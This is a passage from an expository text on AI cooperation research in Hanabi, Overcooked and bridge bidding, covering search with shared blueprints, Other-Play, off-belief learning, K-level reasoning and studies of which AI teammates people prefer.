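4. **Simulate each possible move.** The agent draws a hand from the list according to the probabilities, tries a move, and plays out the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint. It does this at least 100 times for each move and averages the final scores. It then stops simulating moves that are clearly worse than the best one.
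5. **Compare the best move with the blueprint's.** The agent departs from the blueprint only if another move's average is more than 0.05 points higher.

The third step is an application of Bayes' rule. Write *B*(*h*) for the probability the agent gives to holding hand *h*, and π(*a* | *h*) for the probability that its partner takes action *a* on seeing that hand. After the partner does *a*, the new probability is

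*B*′(*h*) = *B*(*h*) π(*a* | *h*) / Σ *B*(*k*) π(*a* | *k*),

where the sum runs over every hand *k* on the list. Because the blueprint always gives one definite action, π is either 1 or 0, and each hand either stays or goes.

Suppose only two hands, A and B, are possible, and they are equally likely. Both contain a red card, so the rules allow a red hint in either case, but the blueprint gives one only for hand A. The agent can make a risky play that gains a point in A and loses one in B, or a safe move worth half a point in both. If its partner hints red, the agent rules out B, makes the risky play and gains a point. Otherwise, it rules out A and makes the safe move for half a point. It averages 0.75 points. Without the convention, the risky play would average zero, so the agent could do no better than the 0.5 points from the safe move.

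### When both players search

The simple version fails if a second player also searches. Suppose Bob holds hand A, but Alice's search shows that a discard is slightly better than the red hint. Bob expects her to follow the blueprint, under which she would have hinted red if he held A, so he wrongly concludes that he holds B.

In multi-agent search, each player reruns the other's search. For every hand he might hold, Bob computes the move Alice's search would have produced, using the same random numbers so that his simulations match hers exactly. He keeps only the hands for which the result matches the move she made.

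To interpret Bob's next move, Alice must rerun his search, which depends on which hands he thinks he might hold. In a post announcing the agent, Facebook AI (2019) gave the example that Bob may think he probably has a red 5. This belief will affect what he does, so Alice has to allow for it even though she can see that he doesn't have one.

The computation grows quickly because a two-player game can start with nearly ten million possible hands. The players agree on a limit beforehand and use the blueprint when rerunning a search would exceed it. They can also wait to rerun a search, because later hints often rule out hands that were possible on an earlier turn. With a limit of 10,000 hands, the players could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one of them searched. Searching together took about a thousand times as many simulations as having one player search. With SmartBot's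 policy as the blueprint, it raised the average score from 24.21 to 24.48.

### The guarantee and the scores

Lerer and colleagues proved that search can't make a team worse on average, apart from an error that shrinks as the agent runs more simulations. If *V* is a team's expected score, then

*V*(search) − *V*(blueprint) ≥ −2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*.

Here *T* is the maximum number of turns, Δ is the range of possible scores, |*A*| is the number of available actions and *N* is the number of simulations per turn. The blueprint's move is always among the options, so the agent can choose a worse one only if its simulations give inaccurate estimates of the average scores. Its loss on a turn is at most twice the largest error in those estimates. The proof adds up these losses over the game by extending the agent's search one turn at a time, with the agent following the blueprint afterwards.

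The bound is very loose. For a game of 60 turns with 20 actions, a 25-point range and 10,000 simulations per turn, it allows a loss of 600 points. It shows that the possible loss approaches zero as the number of simulations grows, but the evidence that search helps with a realistic number of simulations comes from the scores. The averages below are for two-player games, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

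| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Deep Q-network (learned) | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| Simplified Action Decoder (learned) | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

The Simplified Action Decoder held the previous record of 24.08. Search raised it to 24.61, closing more than half of the gap to a perfect 25. Some shuffles make a score of 25 impossible. SmartBot with a single searching player also beat the old record, even though its blueprint involved no learning.

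Facebook AI described the agent as the first to exceed elite human performance, as judged by experienced players. The evidence is informal, because Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on top human players and relied on conversations with experts, who guessed that the best pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games when aiming for them. The claim also compares two copies of a program with two people who know each other's habits, so it does not show how well the program would play with a person.

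Search even improved WTFWThat, a bot that uses a version of the hat-guessing code, raising its average score in three-player games from 24.20 to 24.83. The method needs only a policy that every player follows, and nothing in it favours conventions that people could understand.

Lerer and colleagues also turned the results of search into a new policy by training a neural network on 1.3 million games in which one player had searched with SmartBot's blueprint. The network averaged 23.32 without searching, a little better than SmartBot, and 24.37 when one player searched on top of it. In principle, repeating this cycle could produce better and better conventions, though it might not reach the best one.

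### When the partner does not follow the policy

Now let a person take the partner's place in the example with hands A and B. She has her own habits, and hints red 60% of the time when the agent holds A and 40% of the time when it holds B. When she hints red, the true probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The agent still uses the blueprint to interpret the hint, so it is certain that it holds A. It values the risky play at 1 point and the safe move at 0.5. The risky play is actually worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 points, so the agent chooses it even though the safe move is better.

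She hints red half the time overall. The agent makes the risky play when she does and the safe move otherwise, which gives it an average of 0.35 points. It would average 0.5 if it ignored her hints and always made the safe move. The convention that added 0.25 points with the right partner now lowers the average score by 0.15. The risky play would be the better choice only if the probability of A were above 0.75, which would require her to hint red more than three times as often in A as in B.

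More simulations wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent would draw hand A every time. The rule for departing from the blueprint wouldn't prevent it either, because the risky play appears better by half a point, ten times the threshold. The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply, because its proof assumes the agent's probabilities are accurate.

In a real game, the agent would also mispredict its partner's responses to its own moves, because its simulations assume that she will follow the blueprint for the rest of the game. If she did something that the blueprint wouldn't do for any hand on the list, the agent would remove every hand and have none left to simulate.

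Lerer and colleagues met this last problem when they let two agents search independently, each wrongly assuming that the other followed SmartBot's blueprint. To keep the lists from emptying, they had each agent allow for some uncertainty about its partner's policy. When the agents departed from the blueprint for any apparent gain, they averaged between 13.69 and 14.41 points, depending on how much uncertainty they allowed for. SmartBot averages 22.99 without search. The departures lowered the team's score by about nine points a game because they made both players' beliefs wrong.

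The losses largely disappeared when the agents departed from the blueprint only for larger gains. With a threshold of 0.2 points and the smallest allowance for uncertainty, they averaged 24.18, almost as much as a team with one searching player. The method can therefore cope with a partner who departs from the blueprint rarely and for good reason. A person who had never seen the blueprint would depart from it much more often, and many of her moves would follow other conventions. The experiment did not measure how much this would lower the score, but it shows that a wrong partner model can make a strong agent score much worse, even when its partner is a copy of itself.

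### Search over conventions and conventions for search

In February 2019, before this agent existed, Bard and colleagues distinguished "search over conventions" from "conventions for search", which they also called "conventions over search". The first means finding a joint policy that scores well in self-play. The second, they argued, is what people do. People start with simple conventions that guide their search for the next move, such as making sure that the next player has either something useful to do or a token to spend on a hint, and then rely on each other to work out the rest.

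In an interview for Digital Trends' *The next big challenge for Google’s A.I. is a card game*, Nolan Bard said that search over conventions is technically hard but "at least in principle can be written down". He contrasted this with playing with new teammates, which he said may require a machine to understand their conventions for search.

The search agent starts with a convention, called a blueprint, and looks for the best move on the assumption that its partner will follow it. Lerer and colleagues cite Bard's description of people as doing the same. But people choose conventions that a stranger might share or work out, while the agent uses whichever blueprint its designers supply. The project as a whole was a search over conventions, in which the designers judged both the blueprints and the search by how well a team scored when every member used them.

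Multi-agent search does involve understanding conventions in one respect. When Alice reruns Bob's search, she knows which convention he holds and exactly how it guides his choice, because both players run the same program. If a person replaced Bob, Alice would have no way to find out how that person chose moves, and she would keep rerunning a search the person had never performed.

### The developers' claims about theory of mind

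In its post, Facebook AI said that effective Hanabi players, "whether human or AI", must develop a theory of mind, and made the strong claim that its new search method achieves this. Interviewed for Vanian's (2019) *Facebook’s A.I. Masters the Card Game Hanabi*, Lerer compared the game to driving, where a car has to communicate its actions and "reason about the world based on what other people are doing". GamesBeat's *Facebook’s Hanabi-playing AI achieves state-of-the-art results* reports that his co-author Noam Brown hopes similar systems could help robots, self-driving cars and conversational programs respond better to people.

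The claim has some merit. The agent learns about its own cards from its partner's choices, and it chooses its moves by simulating how its partner will respond. Lerer and colleagues group these two abilities under theory of mind. Multi-agent search goes further, because Alice keeps what Bob might believe separate from what she can see is true. She would misread his moves if she assumed that he knew everything she knew. If theory of mind only means using a model of another player's beliefs to interpret and predict his actions, the agent has a theory of mind for partners that run the same program.

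The objection is that the search agent never has to find out anything about its partner. The third step of the search updates the probabilities of different hands, but not the policy that connects hands to actions. When a human partner does something surprising, she may be trying to say something unusual about the cards, or she may be following a different convention. The agent can consider only the first explanation. It can look up what its partner would have done for each possible hand, which is much easier than working out what a partner is trying to achieve with a hint, as Bob had to do in Alice's game.

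Lerer and colleagues acknowledged this in the research paper, writing that their method assumes perfect knowledge of the other agents' policies. They suggested this would be reasonable for robots working as a team in a factory, or for self-driving cars made by a single company. A car could apply the method to others from the same manufacturer, but pedestrians and human drivers, like those in Lerer's remark about traffic, haven't agreed to follow a blueprint.

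Facebook AI's post also acknowledges that all the results come from self-play, and that the agent doesn't learn about its teammates from one game to the next. In informal tests, it says, search made bots more robust in unexpected situations, such as games with people. This is plausible, because a learned policy can choose badly in a position it never met in training, whereas search at least checks the likely consequences of each move. But the post gives no scores for these games, so we can't tell whether the agent understood its human partners or only made fewer blunders. The same laboratory, now called Meta AI, wrote in 2022 that agents trained in this way without human data had unavoidably picked up arbitrary conventions that made them unsuitable for cooperation with people. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) still describes cooperative reasoning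 with incomplete information as a challenge for teams of artificial agents.

The search procedure doesn't require a machine-invented blueprint. If the designers replaced π in the example with the person's actual habits, 60% in A and 40% in B, the agent would calculate the right odds and make the safe move. Like Eger's intentional agent with its fixed rule, it would do so without modeling why she acts as she does.

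Those percentages are hard to obtain. A designer could estimate them from records if the same position came up hundreds of times, but Hanabi positions seldom repeat, so a partner model has to generalize from other positions. It might do this by learning statistical patterns in human play, or by representing what people are trying to achieve. Some later researchers kept search close to policies learned from human games, while others used methods such as Other-Play to train agents that rely less on arbitrary conventions.

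## Training agents to do without arbitrary conventions

A designer with no records of human play can still train an agent to avoid conventions that a stranger could never guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to do this and explained it with a game about levers.

### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If they pull the same lever, they win its points, and otherwise they get nothing.

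In self-play, an agent learns to pull one of the 1-point levers, because its copy will pull the same one. Chance events in training determine which of the nine it settles on. Two agents from separate training runs therefore have a one in nine chance of agreeing, so their expected cross-play payoff is about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that agents never learn to choose in self-play. Lewis likewise remarked that a salient option could be uniquely bad.

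Other-Play finds the tenth lever by averaging over the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Swapping the labels of two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9 lever isn't, because they pay different amounts. Write *J*(π₁, π₂) for the team's expected score when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximizes

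E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with equal odds, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling, and E is the average over all the draws.

A policy of always pulling the third lever, which is worth 1 point, averages 1/9 because relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a policy of always pulling it averages 0.9. If an agent pulls it with probability *q* and a 1-point lever otherwise, the average is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is highest when *q* is 1. Agents that train separately with Other-Play therefore all pull the 0.9 lever, and their expected cross-play score is 0.9.

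Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, another designer who can't consult her does best to use it too. The proof assumes that nothing outside the game distinguishes the nine levers, but people can often find something that does. Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central Station because of what they knew about New York, and two people facing a row of levers might both pull the one on the far left. An Other-Play agent would ignore the levers' positions, because its designers specified that the levers were interchangeable.

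### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. During training, each player sees the colours in its own random shuffle, so one player's red may be the other's blue. If the players use red to mean "play your first card" and blue to mean "play your second", the shuffles make the code unreliable. A hint still correctly identifies the cards of the named colour, because the shuffle relabels the hint and the cards together.

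The researchers started from the Simplified Action Decoder, the learning method that held the Hanabi record before the search agent. They also tested a version that had to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. They trained 12 agents with each combination and paired them up.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
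| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ, but cross-play scores range from near zero to 22. Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone, although it doesn't involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encouraged agents to act on literal information and on predictions they were confident in.

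Other-Play removes only the conventions that treat one colour differently from another. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is as arbitrary as the red and blue code, but shuffling the colours doesn't affect it.

To test whether the method helped agents play with people, the researchers recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent's team did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (*p* = 0.004). For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people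 on the site Hanab.live.

The averages overstate how well both agents did, because teams that ran out of lives kept their points instead of scoring zero. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Cross-play is also a limited test of how well an agent will play with people. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed from its own only in the random seed, but it still did badly with people.

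### Off-belief learning

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and many conventions don't depend on them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses arbitrary conventions more directly. A convention works only if the player receiving a hint infers more from it than its literal content. Hu and colleagues therefore trained an agent that infers only the literal content, and then let each later agent infer a little more.

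An off-belief agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if the players had followed a fixed policy, π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on.

Write *h* for a possible arrangement of the hidden cards, and *B*₀(*h*) for its probability given what the agent has seen, on the assumption that all past actions came from π₀. The value of an action *a* is

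*Q*(*a*) = Σ *B*₀(*h*) [*r*(*h*, *a*) + *V*₁(*h*, *a*)],

where the sum runs over every *h*. Here *r* is the number of points the action scores at once, and *V*₁ is the expected number of points in the rest of the game if everyone then follows π₁. The agent chooses the action with probability

π₁(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*a*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*b*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over every available action *b*. When *T* is close to zero, the agent nearly always chooses the action with the highest value.

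At the first level, π₀ picks actions at random, so it is equally likely to give a hint for any hand of which the hint is true. In the search agent's use of Bayes' rule, π(*a* | *h*) would then be the same for every such hand and would cancel out. The agent therefore learns only the hint's literal content.

In the earlier example, an agent holds hand A or hand B, both with a red card, and must choose between a risky play and a safe move. A level 1 agent can't infer from a red hint which hand it has, so it makes the safe move and averages 0.5 points whoever its partner is. The agent that relied on a blueprint averaged 0.75 with the right partner, but only 0.35 with the woman with different habits.

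The agent still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob can try to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he guesses correctly, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can switch a light on or off for Bob to see, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point.

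Self-play agents use the light as a code. In half of the training runs "on" means the dog, and in the other half it means the cat, so two agents from different runs score 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. A level 1 Bob treats the light as random and declines to guess unless he can see the pet, in which case he guesses correctly. Alice therefore expects 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 5 from removing the barrier (10 for Bob's correct guess, minus 5 for the removal). She removes it, and agents from different runs score 5 together.

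The researchers proved that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ for a given *T*. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on beliefs that π₀ has already fixed. This determines how the last player will act, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. In self-play, by contrast, the policy and the meaning of hints depend on each other, so many policies are self-consistent.

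A method that avoids conventions can give a unique answer, but it can't do better than chance when only a convention can solve the problem. Suppose the two friends choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's both use off-belief learning. The method needs players to take turns, so let A choose first and B choose without seeing A's choice. B treats A's choice as random, so he expects a one-half chance of meeting A at either restaurant and picks with even odds. A predicts this and also picks with even odds. They meet half the time, as they would under Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

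### Reading a little more at each level

In Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Bard and colleagues' count of the available hints suggested that a team couldn't reach 25 using only the literal content of hints, and these scores show how close it can get. The agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, and the researchers found on inspection that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

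Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, so a level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 player had taken them. Level 1 players spend tokens on facts their partners can use. If Alice points out Bob's red card, that therefore gives a level 2 Bob, but not a level 1 Bob, some reason to think the card is useful. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, a level 2 agent infers that the partner can probably see something wrong with it. A level 3 agent interprets actions as if a level 2 player had taken them, and so on, so the levels could also serve as a scale for how much a player reads into a hint.

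Hu and colleagues compare this hierarchy to the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of conversation that starts with a listener who takes words literally, then adds speakers and listeners who reason about one another.

The researchers tested the agents with Clone Bot, a human proxy, meaning a program that stands in for people. It was trained to predict human players' moves using records of about 241,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena.

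| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 has the lowest score in the table when it plays with copies of itself, but it scores five points more with Clone Bot than Other-Play does. Most of the later improvement with Clone Bot comes at level 2, the first level at which the agent infers what a sensible player would have meant by a move.

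In three-player games the advantage was smaller. The best off-belief agent with Clone Bot was level 2, which averaged 14.09 against Other-Play's 12.18.

### K-level reasoning

Behavioural economists had long used a similar hierarchy, called K-level reasoning, to describe how people reason about each other. A level 0 player acts at random, level 1 gives the best response to level 0, level 2 gives the best response to level 1, and so on. The Other-Play paper tried this in Hanabi without success, and its fifth-level agents averaged only 2.04 points in cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) made the method work in the game.

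A K-level agent assumes that its partner has played at the level below and will keep doing so, while an off-belief agent assumes this only about the past. In the game with the pet, Alice, as a level 1 K-level agent, expects Bob to act at random even if he can see the pet. Removing the barrier would lose her nearly 5 points on average, so she ends the game for 1 point. In Hanabi, a level 1 K-level agent has no reason to give hints, because a random partner won't use them. Such an agent averages about 4 points with a copy of itself, compared with nearly 21 for a level 1 off-belief agent.

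When Cui and colleagues finished training each level of the hierarchy before starting the next, their level 5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. They had learned the quirks of one partner. With unfamiliar level 4 agents, they lost all their lives in about a fifth of games, compared with 0.4% with their training partner.

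The researchers then trained all five levels at once. Each agent's partner kept changing, so the partner's quirks were no longer worth learning. A changing partner's actions also reveal less about the cards, which pushed the agents to rely more on literal content. The level 5 agents now averaged 23.47 with their own level 4 partner and 23.16 with the others.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
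|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3.95 | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| Level 2 | 14.97 | 15.67 | 9.95 |
| Level 3 | 20.00 | 20.67 | 13.38 |
| Level 4 | 21.28 | 21.05 | 14.09 |
| Level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The agent in the last row trained with partners from every level, mostly the top two. This is an example of training with varied partners. Cui and colleagues report that the agent set a record with Clone Bot, beating the 16.00 scored by level 4 of off-belief learning. But the off-belief paper gives 16.76 for that level, so it isn't clear which method is better. K-level reasoning has a practical advantage because it needs neither a list of symmetries nor the ability to restart the game from imagined positions.

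### What people thought of the Other-Play agent

Average scores may not reflect what a game was like for the person playing it, so Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) recorded scores and also asked people about their partners in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They chose SmartBot, the strongest hand-coded bot in self-play, and the Other-Play agent with card prediction as the partners. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

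Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. After every game, they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale. At the end, participants compared the two agents.

Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709), but there were too few participants to establish that the agents were equally good. In the survey, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and said they understood it better. They also thought it understood them better and was the better player. Only the ratings of mental effort showed no clear difference, and some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with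 it. After it ignored several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Three participants did well with the Other-Play agent, reaching 24 points in a game, but all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy.

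The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced gave the Other-Play agent much lower ratings than the ten novices did, though both groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts act by recognizing familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner behaves unexpectedly. More experienced players also tended to score higher with SmartBot, but the corresponding trend with the Other-Play agent was not significant.

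Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners that have also trained for zero-shot coordination. People, however, usually learn Hanabi with agreed conventions. SmartBot is designed for partners that share its policy, but because that policy uses common human conventions, people may play more like SmartBot's intended partners than Other-Play's.

We can't tell from the experiment whether people dislike partners without conventions, because Other-Play doesn't remove all conventions. Its developers noticed that an agent trained without card prediction tended to give a colour hint either to tell its partner to save a card or to prepare for a rank hint that would clarify it. They thought this habit was easy to understand but not typical of experienced players. The agent in the experiment may have had similar habits.

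### Which teammates people prefer

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with eight agents, including SmartBot, Other-Play, off-belief agents at levels 1, 2 and 4, and a bot that moved at random. Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, not knowing what either was. The first game with each was for practice. After each set of games, participants rated their partner on six statements about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers combined these ratings into one.

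The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike learned partners in general. Participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally, unlike in 2021, possibly because the two studies recruited different people. Most of the 2021 participants were experienced players, who had been the harshest judges of Other-Play, while the later participants came from university mailing lists and a general pool of research volunteers.

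The researchers paid participants a dollar for each point of their average score, but scores only weakly predicted how participants rated their partners. Excluding the random bot, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of AI agent did not predict its rating from people. Other-Play had the highest such average, 16.40, but people rated it low. The variety of an agent's actions predicted ratings slightly better than participants' scores did, with a correlation of 0.30.

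People reacted strongly to moves that looked irrational. They could click a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the clicks after an agent played a card, the agent should already have known that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the clicks after a discard, it should have known that the card was playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in such discards goes with a 9-point drop in a rating that runs up to 35. This estimate is shaky because no agent except the random bot made these discards more than about 0.5% of the time. The correlations also compare only seven agents.

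People can prefer good behaviour over points in games other than Hanabi, too. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 comparison of performance and preference, people and bots collected circles together, and one participant liked a bot because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target". Preference and performance can also agree. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 48 of 66 people ranked the agent that predicts its partner's intention above two others, and that agent also had the highest average score, 476 against 370 and 356.

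### Does removing conventions bring a machine closer to people?

Removing arbitrary conventions clearly removes an obstacle to cooperating with strangers. The Simplified Action Decoder averaged less than one point with Clone Bot, while level 1 of off-belief learning averaged 13.56 without learning anything about people. Any two players share literal content, so strangers can start from it, and people seem to like partners that do.

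But people infer more from a move than its literal content. A Clone Bot paired with a level 4 off-belief agent averages 16.76 points, compared with 21.01 for two Clone Bots and 24.10 for two level 4 off-belief agents. The mixed partners probably each miss some of what the other's moves mean. General skill can't explain the lower score, since the off-belief agent is a stronger player than Clone Bot.

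Agents trained at the higher levels of off-belief learning also develop conventions of their own. Hu and colleagues tested them with Color Bot, which mostly uses colour hints to point out playable cards, and Rank Bot, which mostly uses rank hints. From level 1 to level 4, the average score with Color Bot rose steadily from 13.21 to 21.78. With Rank Bot it rose from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 at level 4. The agents were learning to expect one style of hint at the expense of the other. Separate training runs produce the same style because they all start from the same random player and follow the same steps. People have a different starting point, and the training gives the agent no information about what it is.

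These results are mixed evidence for the claim that a machine must understand how its partner uses conventions. An agent can become a much better partner for a human proxy without knowing any human conventions, and it improves further when it reasons about why a sensible player would have given a hint. This is some support for modelling the reasoning behind a partner's actions, although the higher levels are also better players in general. But the agent always assumes that its partner reasons at the previous level of the same hierarchy, and never considers that a human partner might have different conventions.

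Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people discard as predictably as possible and often adapt to each other during a game. Off-belief learning captures neither behavior. It also doesn't teach the convention Bob needs in the finesse. A capable off-belief agent in his seat might work out that it holds a red 1, but it would have to learn from people the H-Group's left-to-right rule for finding the card.

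## Learning from records of human play

A program can learn a habit such as the H-Group's left-to-right rule from games between people who follow it. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. Researchers built Clone Bot this way and used it to test agents that had finished training. An agent can also train with a clone as its partner, so that it adapts to human habits before it plays with people.

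### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tried this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points, then start again. Both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has hidden information to hint about, but they can still block each other or waste time on the same job. The researchers designed five kitchens that make coordination hard in different ways. In one, the cooks walk round a ring and collide if they choose opposite directions. In another, neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

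Pairs of people recruited online played 12 to 17 usable games in each kitchen. Carroll and colleagues trained one clone on half of these games and a second clone, kept as a test partner, on the other half. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its score by trial and error, to train a "human-aware" agent with the first clone as its partner. Agents that started with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the work, so in four of the kitchens the human-aware agent trained with a copy of itself first and gradually switched to the clone.

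For comparison, the researchers trained some agents only with copies of themselves and others in a small population that learned together. Both kinds scored very well with the partners they had trained with. When paired with the test clone, they struggled to score as well as even the first clone, which only imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was significant over both the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population agent (*p* < 0.01). This analysis excluded 41 games because the player did nothing, the game ended early, or the player ignored the task and tested the agent's limits. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over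 the self-play agent fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues also describe how the agents behaved, though they call these observations speculative. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom pot. In the ring, it acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and, when carrying onions, usually adapted to the person's choice of route.

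The benefit was smaller with people than with the test clone, probably because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in it. People learned to keep out of the way, which the clone couldn't do.

The clone may have helped because it acted more randomly than a self-play agent, rather than because it resembled people. Training with a more random partner exposes an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give a reason to take it seriously. They trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked and saved each one before training, halfway through and at the end. Then they trained a new agent to play with all 96 saved versions. In games with 114 people, it scored higher than an agent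 trained with a clone, and people preferred it.

Training with unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones helped the new agent's teams deliver 10.6 soups per game with a human proxy, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with fully trained partners. However, Strouse and colleagues trained their clones on only five human games per kitchen, divided between a training partner and a test partner, so a better clone might have closed the gap.

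Training with varied partners may be enough in Overcooked because a cook can see what their partner is carrying and where they are going. Self-play agents are much less likely to come up with the conventions of a human language or bidding system, however many of them a designer trains.

### Bridge bidding

In bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards that nobody else can see. The players bid in an auction before playing the cards. Each bid names a target number of tricks and a trump suit, or no trumps, and must be higher than the last bid. The side that makes the final bid scores points if it meets its target and loses points if it doesn't.

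High targets earn large bonuses, so partners use low bids to tell each other about their hands and find out whether a high target is realistic. Players have devised many incompatible bidding systems, and some partnerships keep hundreds of pages of notes. A bid can therefore mean something to a partner that a stranger couldn't work out from the rules.

Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, trained an agent to use a bidding system people already know. They started with WBridge5, a strong hand-coded program. It was set to bid Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular with casual partners. Training had three parts.

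1. **Imitation.** A neural network learned from a million deals played by WBridge5. It predicted 93.9% of the program's bids on deals it hadn't seen.
2. **Search.** The agent considers up to four bids that the network thinks likely. It deals out the hidden cards at random many times, favouring deals that would explain the bids so far, and simulates the rest of the auction after each candidate bid. It then raises the probability of the bids that did well.
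3. **Policy iteration.** A new network learns to imitate the bids that search recommends, and the agent searches again with the improved network. The simulated partner always bids like the original imitation of WBridge5.

The fixed partner in the third part keeps the agent from inventing its own conventions. If the agent tries a bid with a private meaning, the simulated partner misunderstands it and the bid scores badly.

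Lockhart and colleagues also trained a version whose simulated partner improved along with it. They measured both versions in IMPs, tournament bridge's scale for score differences. The table's middle column compares each agent with WBridge5 itself as a partner for WBridge5. The last column shows how two copies of the agent score against a WBridge5 pair.

| Agent | As WBridge5's partner | With its own copy |
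|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Trained with a fixed partner, plus search | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Trained with an improving partner, plus search | +0.12 | +0.85 |

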